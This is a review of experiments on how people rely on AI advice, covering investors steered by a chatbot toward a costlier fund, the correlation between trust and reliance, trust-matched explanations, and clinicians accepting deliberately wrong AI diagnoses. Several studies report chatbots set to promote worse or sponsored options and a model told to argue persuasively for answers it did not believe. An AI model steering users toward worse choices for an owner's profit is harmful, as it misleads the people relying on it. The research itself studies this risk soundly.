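To measure over-reliance in an investment decision, researchers need a choice that is wrong for everyone. Such choices are hard to find because people with different tolerances for risk can reasonably invest different amounts, and a poor decision can still turn out well if the market rises. Greubel and colleagues asked participants to choose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees, so the fund with the higher fee was the wrong choice for everyone.

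Participants first decided how much of a fixed income to invest in each period, with the rest going into a savings account. They then chose a fund provider. One charged a lower commission on every purchase, and the other a lower management fee, which it took from the final value of the fund. With *x* as the amount invested each period, *β* as the commission and *α* as the management fee, the investor ends up with

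(*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) × growth of the index

Because the growth term is the same for both funds, the better provider is the one with the larger (*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*), whatever the market does. In an invented example, Provider A charges a commission of 2 and a management fee of 6%, while Provider B charges a commission of 6 and a management fee of 2%.

| Invested each period | Left after A's fees, before growth | Left after B's fees, before growth | Better provider |
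|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 × 0.94 = 45.12 | 44 × 0.98 = 43.12 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.94 = 92.12 | 94 × 0.98 = 92.12 | Neither |
| 200 | 198 × 0.94 = 186.12 | 194 × 0.98 = 190.12 | B |

Someone who invests 50 each period will get more from A than from B, whether there is a boom or a crash. Economists say A dominates B for this investor. No attitude to risk could make B the better choice, so if she picks B on an adviser's recommendation, she has accepted wrong advice.

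Participants in the experiment could check the recommendation without doing the full calculation. They could convert the commission to a percentage of the amount invested, add the management fee, and choose the provider with the lower total. For an investment of 50 in the example, the totals are 6% + 4% = 10% for A and 2% + 12% = 14% for B. This is harder than adding up the price of a bat and a ball, mainly because participants first have to think of the method.

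### How far the chatbot changed people's choices

Some participants chose a provider without advice. Others could talk to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to the same kind of chatbot presented as their bank's, or to another participant acting as a financial adviser. Each adviser had to promote a randomly chosen provider. Investors earned more for better decisions, and human advisers earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they were promoting (University of Bayreuth, 2026).

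Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,700 participants. The neutral chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The share choosing correctly fell from 64% without advice to 34% with the misleading chatbot.

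The comparison group had no advice, so the misleading chatbot caused the 29.3-point rise in mistakes. Since 64% of people would have chosen correctly on their own, the chatbot must have changed the minds of at least 46% of them (29.3 / 64). By the same reasoning, the helpful chatbot corrected at least about 65% of those who would have chosen wrongly (23.6 / 36).

These minimum figures suggest that people were somewhat more receptive to right advice than to wrong advice, but their judgement gave them only limited protection against wrong advice. Perhaps some of them checked the fees, or perhaps the chatbot could argue more convincingly for the better fund.

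These figures imply that such a chatbot would have to promote the right fund more than about 55% of the time to improve investors' choices on average, assuming investors responded to it as they did here. The threshold was lower in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, at about 36%, because people there often made the same mistakes without the chatbot.

### Human advisers and a bank with an interest

The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers, whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one. When both promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it was 9.9 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with human advisers. When both promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better fund was 13.6 points lower with the chatbot. Advisers who worked in finance were more persuasive than the other human advisers but less persuasive than the chatbot.

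Transcripts of the conversations showed few obvious reasons for the AI's advantage. The AI and the humans exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors, used similar arguments about fees and gave clear recommendations about equally often. The AI's replies were longer, more analytical and more similar to one another. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the advantage. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations, so its ratings may favour its own style. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

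Greubel and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than human advisers, while Musso and Kappes found that the two had equal influence. Musso and Kappes's participants received a recommendation, whereas Greubel and colleagues' participants had a conversation, which gives a fluent adviser more chance to argue. An AI may be more persuasive than a person when both can explain their advice, but not when both only give a number.

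Greubel and colleagues also gave some investors a reason to doubt the chatbot's advice. In the bank version, another participant played the bank and received a bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. The researchers told investors about this bonus, yet the bank's chatbot influenced them about as much as the neutral one. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from Salvi and colleagues (2026), who found that chatbots led people to choose sponsored products and that explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

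If people follow an AI largely because they believe it acts in their interest, they should become more careful when they learn that its owner profits from their choice. The disclosure did not make investors more careful, which is evidence against benevolence as a main reason for reliance, but only if the disclosure lowered trust. Some investors may have paid little attention to it. Others may have trusted the bank's motives less but kept or gained trust in other respects, because they thought that a bank that admits its interest is honest, or that it knows a lot about funds.

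## Two studies that compared reported trust with reliance

Two recent studies asked people how much they trusted an AI and recorded whether they followed its advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, while *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.25. Much of the difference comes from how the correlations were calculated, since the first study used averages over many decisions and the second used data from individual people.

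### Trust reported after every problem

Srinivasan and Thomason gave each participant 30 problems. Participants answered each one alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer, which earned them 10 cents if it was right. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, based on all the problems so far. The researchers used this rating to predict what each participant would do on the next problem.

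Sixty people with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-choice school science questions. Half had an AI that was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately, and the other half had an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time. Another 20 participants, all doctors, diagnosed fictional patients from their symptoms, choosing among four conditions with help from an AI that stated its confidence accurately. Without help, people got 67% of the science questions right and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right. The researchers simulated the AI and randomized which of its answers were wrong.

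They kept only the problems on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's and grouped these by the participant's latest trust rating. For each trust level, they calculated how often participants switched to the AI's answer. They then correlated trust level with this switching rate, giving more weight to levels with more decisions.

| Measure | Correlation with trust in the three groups |
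|---|---|
| Switching to the AI's answer | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Over-reliance (switching when the AI was wrong) | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Under-reliance (not switching when the AI was right) | −0.90 to −0.74 |

Doctors accepted more of the AI's diagnoses, both correct and incorrect, when they trusted it more. They accepted 26% of its incorrect diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

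Srinivasan and Thomason report p < 0.001 for every correlation. But a correlation of 0.50 across eleven trust levels would have a p-value of about 0.12, so their test must have treated each decision, not each trust level, as a data point. Each person made many decisions, so the data points were not independent, and the correlations are less certain than the p-values indicate.

### Trust reported once

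Spillner and colleagues recruited 300 people, of whom 298 finished the study. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They looked at the grades, family background and finances of 15 second-year students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student, and its predictions were correct for 11 of the 15. About half of the participants made a first decision before seeing the prediction, and the rest saw it immediately. Participants received a fixed payment and did not learn how many of their decisions were right until the end.

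After the last student, participants answered a questionnaire about their trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their trust correlated at 0.25 with how often they agreed with the AI (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35). Among those who had decided first, trust also correlated at 0.25 with how often they switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it (0.09 to 0.39). Trust thus accounted for only about 6% of the variation in either measure. Spillner and colleagues did not report a separate correlation between trust and over-reliance.

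The same result can be converted to percentage points using the published standard deviations. On average, participants who scored one point higher on the trust scale agreed with the AI about 5 percentage points more often and switched to its answer about 10 percentage points more often.

### Averages and individuals

Averaging can produce a near-perfect correlation from a modest effect. Suppose trust has five levels, with the same number of decisions at each. People accept 40% of the advice at level 1, and the rate rises by 5 percentage points per level to 60% at level 5. These five averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1.0.

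A single decision is much harder to predict. Someone at the highest trust level still rejects 40% of the advice, and someone at the lowest accepts 40% of it. The standard deviation of trust in the example is 1.41, and that of a yes-or-no decision that comes out "yes" half the time is 0.5. The correlation across single decisions is therefore

0.05 × 1.41 / 0.5 = 0.14

Spillner and colleagues compared people, which gives a result between these two. Averaging a person's acceptance rate over 15 decisions removes only some of the chance in each decision. People with the same trust may also differ in how readily they take advice, for instance because some are more confident in their own judgement.

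| What the researcher correlates with trust | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average acceptance at each trust level | 1.00 |
| Each person's acceptance over 15 decisions, if people differ only in trust | 0.48 |
| Each person's acceptance over 15 decisions, if people with equal trust also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points | 0.29 |
| Single decisions | 0.14 |

In every row, each additional level of trust raises acceptance by 5 percentage points, roughly the increase Spillner and colleagues found for agreement. If they had sorted their participants into five equal groups by trust and correlated the groups' averages, the correlation would probably have been about 0.9.

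Percentages can also be converted into correlations. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses at high trust and 8% at lower trust. Across single decisions, that difference corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.25, whatever share of the decisions was made at high trust. For their rejection of right diagnoses, the maximum is about 0.28. The two studies may therefore have found effects of fairly similar size.

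Acceptance rises fairly steadily with trust, as the high correlations show, but the low correlations mean that trust only weakly predicts what a particular person will do. A hospital, for example, could not learn much from its doctors' trust ratings about which of them would accept a wrong diagnosis.

The two studies also differ in a way that averaging does not explain. Srinivasan and Thomason's trust levels combine people who always give high ratings with people whose trust has just risen, while Spillner and colleagues compared only different people with one another. Someone may follow the AI more on days when she trusts it more, even if more trusting people follow it no more than others do. To separate these two patterns, researchers would have to compare each person's ratings with that person's later decisions.

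### When and how researchers ask about trust

Srinivasan and Thomason asked about trust just before each new decision, so the decision could not have affected the rating. But the AI's earlier performance could have affected both. A participant whom the AI has just misled may lower her rating and reject the next recommendation for the same reason.

Like Shaw and Nave, Spillner and colleagues asked participants about their trust only at the end, so the participants' decisions may have affected their ratings. The researchers also point out that some participants may have trusted the AI simply because its predictions matched their own.

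Even when people are asked about their trust repeatedly, their answers may not closely match their reliance. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) measured trust throughout a colour identification task. The reliability of an automated aid rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants relied on the aid more when it was more reliable, but the two groups did not differ in trust.

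The number of trust questions probably doesn't explain why the two main studies found different correlations between trust and reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason asked one question, about how much participants trusted the AI to help them with the task. Spillner and colleagues used a longer questionnaire that included items on the AI's reliability and technical competence. Several questions usually measure an attitude more precisely than one, so the longer questionnaire should have raised the correlation that Spillner and colleagues found.

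The subject of the questions seems to matter more. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* compares three questionnaires in 146 people whose first judgement about a medical case differed from the AI's. Trust in the AI's health advice correlated with reliance on it at 0.35. The correlation was 0.24 for a questionnaire about automated systems in general and 0.07 for one about people's general tendency to trust. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain.

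*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a three-item trust scale developed by McGrath and colleagues (2025) responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation between trust, rated on a ten-point scale, and following an automated aid was 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in another. The study had only 42 participants in total, so both figures are imprecise.

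A correlation also depends on how much people differ in trust. Most of Spillner and colleagues' participants gave ratings near the middle of the scale, with a mean of 3.22 and a standard deviation of 0.63. If their ratings had been evenly spread from 1 to 5, and agreement had still risen by 5 percentage points with each point of trust, the correlation would have been about 0.50 instead of 0.25. All participants used an equally accurate AI and got no feedback on its answers, so they had little reason to differ more in trust.

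### Deciding before seeing the advice

Spillner and colleagues also tested whether people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to an answer first. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had suggested that they do, but in this study deciding first multiplied the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by about 1.6 (coefficient 0.46, p = 0.001). The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a student were more open to a second opinion. However, the AI was wrong about only four students, and everyone saw the same four, so other cases might give a different result.

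Deciding before seeing the AI's prediction had no overall effect on trust, but it changed how explanations affected trust. Among people who decided first, those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust than those who did not (3.34 against 3.20). Among people who saw the prediction immediately, those who saw explanations reported slightly less trust (3.09 against 3.25). Participants who said they knew more about the subject trusted the AI more but did not rely on it significantly more.

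These differences in trust were too small to test whether changing trust changes reliance. If each point of trust changes agreement by 5 percentage points, a difference of 0.15 points would change agreement by less than one percentage point.

### Pooled results

The average correlation between trust and reliance is even lower in older research on automation. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected correlations from studies in which people used automation or agreed with its recommendations. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. She reports 0.13 in her discussion, and weighting the correlations in her table by sample size gives about 0.16, but these differences are too small to matter much.

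The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. One article reported a significant correlation for one form of reliance but gave no figure for a non-significant correlation, so the average may be slightly too high.

The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also examined experiments that changed how reliable the automation was. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. Researchers who see trust rise after a system improves can therefore expect a smaller rise in reliance.

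The average of 0.15 is much lower than the 0.41 Zhang and colleagues found for trust and intention to use AI assistants. People usually report trust and intention in the same questionnaire, whereas many things besides trust affect reliance.

Self-confidence also affects reliance. Patton reviews earlier studies in which people used automation more when they trusted it more than their own ability, and she found the same pattern in her experiments. Suppose one person rates her trust in a system at 7 out of 10 and her confidence in her own ability at 9, while another rates his at 5 and 3. She will probably do the task herself and he will probably use the system, although she trusts it more.

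Reliance also depends on the task. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 military aviators as they handled several simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They switched it on more for tasks such as tracking and managing resources, and more often followed prompts to use it when their workload was high. But with only 17 participants, the researchers would probably have missed a correlation as small as Patton's average.

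Recent studies of AI advice have found somewhat stronger links than Patton's average. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people's trust correlated at 0.43 with agreeing with the AI and at −0.29 with using the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This fits the idea that trust leads to over-reliance by making people check less. But the correlations might also arise because people who dislike checking see fewer of the AI's mistakes and so report more trust.

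*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with about 220 dermatologists, in which trust explained 5.8% of the variance in reliance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.24. Dermatologists with more trust were more likely to adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer, and less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI was wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variance in these two measures, but its test statistics show that these figures are correlations, of 0.24 and −0.21, so trust explained only about 6% and 4% of the variance.

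### Explanations matched to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason used their trust ratings to decide when the AI should explain itself. Their full procedure works as follows.

1. After each problem, the user rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.
2. If the rating is 4 or lower, the AI's next answer comes with three or four sentences arguing for it. The user has to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision.
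3. If the rating is 9 or 10, the next answer comes with one or two reasons why it might be wrong.
4. If the rating is between 5 and 8, the user sees only the answer and the AI's confidence, as usual.

In one case, a seven-year-old boy had a fever, a hoarse voice and pain around his right tonsil, and the AI's diagnosis was laryngitis. A doctor with low trust would read that the hoarseness and a recent cold pointed to laryngitis, while a doctor with high trust would read that the position of the pain might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis instead. The language model GPT-4o wrote these texts in advance. It was instructed to argue convincingly for each option even if it did not believe that option was correct, so users also saw persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

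The researchers first tested each kind of explanation separately, with new participants. Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. Counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. These figures cover only problems on which the user and the AI initially disagreed. Combining the two kinds gave better results overall than either kind alone, for both science questions and diagnoses.

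They then repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group.

| Result with the real model | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The supporting explanations probably helped people to tell good advice from bad, for instance by exposing weak reasoning, rather than just making them accept the AI's answers more often. On the science questions, when a person who is right 67% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 71% of the time, the AI will be right in only about 55% of cases. Accepting its answer more often would therefore improve people's accuracy very little. With the overconfident AI, the figure is about 47%, so accepting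 more of its answers indiscriminately would make people slightly less accurate. Yet supporting explanations brought the largest improvements with that AI.

Showing explanations on every problem worked less well. Supporting explanations shown this way made doctors less accurate, and counter-explanations made participants with high trust do worse when the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations saw too many misleading ones and stopped believing them. But people may also pay more attention to explanations that appear only occasionally. A group that saw them at random moments would have shown whether the benefit came from matching them to trust.

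People with high trust over-relied on the AI less when they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing its answer, even without an explanation. For people with low trust, a 10-second message before the answer saying that the AI was thinking made little difference.

The results at very low and very high trust depend heavily on a few people. When the researchers calculated reliance separately for each person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough decisions at these levels. The explanations may also have changed people's later trust ratings, and therefore which decisions counted as low-trust or high-trust.

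These experiments varied the explanations, not trust itself. They show that a trust rating can help an AI system choose when to explain its answer. The rating could be useful for this even if trust does not cause reliance.

Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that explanations and similar measures improved appropriate reliance, five found that they made it worse, and six found no clear effect.

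An AI system using Srinivasan and Thomason's method would also have to keep asking users how much they trust it. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the AI's record of right and wrong answers and similar information, but their best estimate correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51 and was often wrong about when trust was very low or very high. Asking made little difference to how often people switched to the AI's answer (48.6% for those who rated their trust and 49.9% for those who did not). But participants learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct.

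## Nurses, physicians and radiologists given wrong AI advice

Clinicians often have to accept or reject an AI's advice long before anyone knows the right diagnosis. But unlike people trying to remember details of a film, they can check the advice against their professional knowledge. If that knowledge keeps them from relying too much on AI, they should usually reject wrong advice when experiments deliberately give it to them.

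Many of these experiments do not measure trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that only 57 measured it, mostly by asking people to rate it.

### Twenty-one cases with eleven wrong recommendations

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recorded both trust and decisions in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel and gave each 21 vignettes, short descriptions of fictional patients with common complaints. Each came with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Ten of the recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong.

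Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. Their trust score was the average of the three ratings. They learned whether the recommendation was right only after submitting these answers. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
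|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 568 of 680 (84%) | 374 of 748 (50%) |
| Rejected | 112 of 680 (16%) | 374 of 748 (50%) |

Participants trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than correct ones (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), after adjustment for perceived case difficulty and other differences. The first four recommendations were all correct. In one of the two sets of cases, the average trust score then fell from 5.4 to 3.6 at the first wrong recommendation, before anyone had received feedback on an error. Still, 28 of the 68 participants accepted that recommendation.

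Overall, participants made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one. Their judgement therefore helped, even though they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations.

### Doubting advice and accepting it anyway

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that people may trust wrong advice less and still not reject it. This is possible because trust is a matter of degree, while the decision is yes or no. Suppose a nurse accepts any recommendation she rates above 4 for trust. If she gives most of them a 6 and a doubtful one a 4.5, her doubt lowers her rating but doesn't change her decision. She may also accept the doubtful one because she has no better diagnosis to offer.

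However, the same averages could occur even if nobody acted against their doubts. If half of the participants rated a wrong recommendation 5 and accepted it, and the other half rated it 3 and rejected it, the average rating would be 4 and the acceptance rate 50%. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether each person's ratings predicted that person's decisions, and they acknowledge that participants may not have recognized the errors they accepted.

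Participants also seem to have separated right from wrong advice at least as well in their decisions as in their trust ratings. Acceptance rates for right and wrong advice differed by 34 percentage points, or about 0.7 standard deviations for a yes-or-no decision, while trust scores differed by about 0.4. This comparison is rough, because only the trust figure is adjusted for other differences and because some people give high ratings to everything. But it gives little reason to think that participants' trust was better informed than their decisions.

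*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* provides more direct evidence of people acting against their own judgement. In this simulation, radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) chose a category for how suspicious each breast image looked, then decided how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the resident chose the right category, the resident still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. Perhaps the residents felt able to disagree with the AI about an image but not to take responsibility for sending a patient home.

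### How far the nurse study can be trusted

Choudhury and colleagues measured trust with three questions, one of which was how likely the participant was to act on the recommendation. Someone who had just accepted it would probably answer favourably. The decision also came first on the screen, so participants may have chosen trust ratings that justified it. Both the question and the order should make trust and acceptance agree more closely, so neither can explain why people accepted advice they trusted less.

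In one set of cases, the page advanced after 45 seconds, and participants left 50 decisions blank, which the researchers counted as rejections. If the blank decisions are excluded, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations (374 of 724) and rejected 13% of right ones (86 of 654). Excluding them hardly changes over-reliance but lowers under-reliance by about a fifth.

The participants are a bigger limitation. Nurses monitor patients and decide when to call for help, but they do not usually make primary care diagnoses, so many were judging advice outside their normal work. The study included only nine physicians, too few to show whether physicians would have done better. No one independently checked participants' licences. ChatGPT drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as a reference, and only one physician approved them.

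The AI was also wrong 52% of the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Participants who accept half of its errors adopt about 26 wrong recommendations per 100 cases. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time and they accepted half of its errors, they would adopt two or three per 100. But they might well accept a larger share, since people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

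Finally, everyone given the same set of cases saw the same errors in the same order, so part of the 0.77-point difference in trust may come from the particular cases rather than from the wrong recommendations.

Participants who more strongly intended to use AI in their work trusted individual recommendations more (0.39 points per point of intention). Their general trust in AI before the study did not clearly predict their trust in individual recommendations (0.07 points per point of general trust, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.26). The two attitudes probably overlap, which makes their separate contributions hard to estimate.

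### Radiologists reading mammograms

An earlier experiment found much greater over-reliance among specialists doing their own job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, though the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

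| Radiologists' experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to choose the right category, but still chose wrongly more than half the time.

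These figures do not show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with unaided reading. A radiologist who would have found the right category 60% of the time alone might reach 80% with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, although the gap between the two conditions is 60. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems.

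The ten correct suggestions at the start presumably made radiologists trust the system more. But every radiologist saw those suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether radiologists would have resisted the later errors better without them. Low self-confidence is another possible explanation for accepting the errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups.

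*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They changed the category roughly equally often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, because they trusted it more than their first judgement, and for other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. These are the residents' own explanations, but they suggest that trust may often make people surer of an answer without changing it.

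Unlike the mammography study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also tested readers without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the false alarms may have misled very experienced readers too.

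A false alarm gives readers a mark to examine, but an AI can also err by missing a cancer and marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

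### Dermatologists who mostly kept their own answers

Dermatologists in one experiment made the opposite mistake. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of about 15 years of experience rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its answers were wrong. Trust only weakly predicted their reliance on the AI.

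When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the final answer was right only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). Dermatologists who started with the right answer kept it in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong (487 of 569). Their overall accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, although accepting every AI answer would have raised it to 79%. They missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake and made 82 new mistakes after seeing wrong AI advice.

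These figures partly reflect how Küper and colleagues scored the answers. A rating counted as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or at most 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion after seeing an AI rating of 80 would have moved halfway towards the advice but still been scored as wrong. But reliance was also low when measured by weight of advice, which averaged only about 0.1, compared with 0.43 among Musso and Kappes's investors.

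These dermatologists avoided most of the AI's errors largely by ignoring its advice. They gave correct advice only slightly more weight than incorrect advice. Someone who never looked at the AI's answers would avoid all its errors but also gain nothing from it.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* was a pilot study of 50 general practitioners who assessed skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their diagnostic accuracy from 74% to 87%, but only 10% managed to disagree with the AI when its diagnosis was wrong. Those who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting the errors. Knowledge of the particular condition may therefore protect against wrong advice better than general medical training does.

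### Whether experience improves judgement or only lowers reliance

Experienced clinicians might accept fewer wrong recommendations because they are better at spotting errors or because they take less advice of any kind. The AI is more useful to them only in the first case.

Küper and colleagues' results fit the second explanation. Dermatologists with more experience trusted the AI less, and lower trust was associated with following less of its advice, both right and wrong. But 20 more years of experience lowered the weight of advice by only about 0.02 through reduced trust. Accuracy gains from the AI did not differ significantly between dermatologists with more than five years of experience and those with less.

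Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found some evidence that qualified radiographers are better than students at spotting wrong AI advice. Radiographers take X-rays and in some cases also interpret them. The study compared 54 students with 40 qualified radiographers, who each judged three examinations of the arm or hand for signs of injury or disease. The AI first showed which parts of the image had influenced it and then gave its diagnosis, which was right for only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

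| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right, before and after its advice | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, before and after its advice | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| Said the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Trust in the AI from 0 to 5, at the start and end | 4.1 → 3.4 | 3.9 → 3.2 |

Right advice improved qualified radiographers' accuracy slightly more than students', and wrong advice reduced it less than half as much, although the qualified radiographers changed their minds less often. This suggests that they were judging the advice and not just sticking to their first answers. But the accuracy figures after wrong advice come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by qualified radiographers, so chance could easily explain the difference between the groups.

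Trust explains little here, because the two groups started with almost equal trust and lost the same amount. Participants were not given the right answers during the study, so, like Choudhury and colleagues' participants, they seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the advice. The final average is slightly uncertain because 16 people had stopped answering by then.

In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants with more than ten years of experience lowered their trust in wrong recommendations by 0.70 points more than less experienced participants did. The difference in trust between right and wrong advice was also larger among more self-confident participants, and smaller when a case seemed difficult. These results, which the researchers treat as exploratory, concern trust ratings rather than decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted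 decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, also reports that experts and self-confident users are less likely to follow wrong advice.

### Wrong answers with convincing sources

Experience may help less when an AI supplies what looks like evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had practised for at least ten years after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from a textbook and clinical guidelines. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answers.

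The advice raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time, far more often than Küper and colleagues' dermatologists did. Specialists in the same field can rely heavily on one AI and hardly at all on another, because answering multiple-choice questions with sources is a different task from judging an image on a scale.

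| | No passage seemed to support the model | At least one passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's right answer after a wrong first answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

The model was right much more often when physicians found a passage that supported its answer, so it was sensible to look for one. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. When physicians who had the correct answer took such a passage as support for a wrong one, they usually switched.

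Chanda and colleagues did not vary the support experimentally, so some physicians may have found a wrong answer plausible for other reasons and then read an ambiguous passage as supporting it. The results for wrong answers also rest on only 48 decisions. Still, they suggest how a specialist can come to trust a wrong answer even if she checks the sources.

### Randomized trials with physicians

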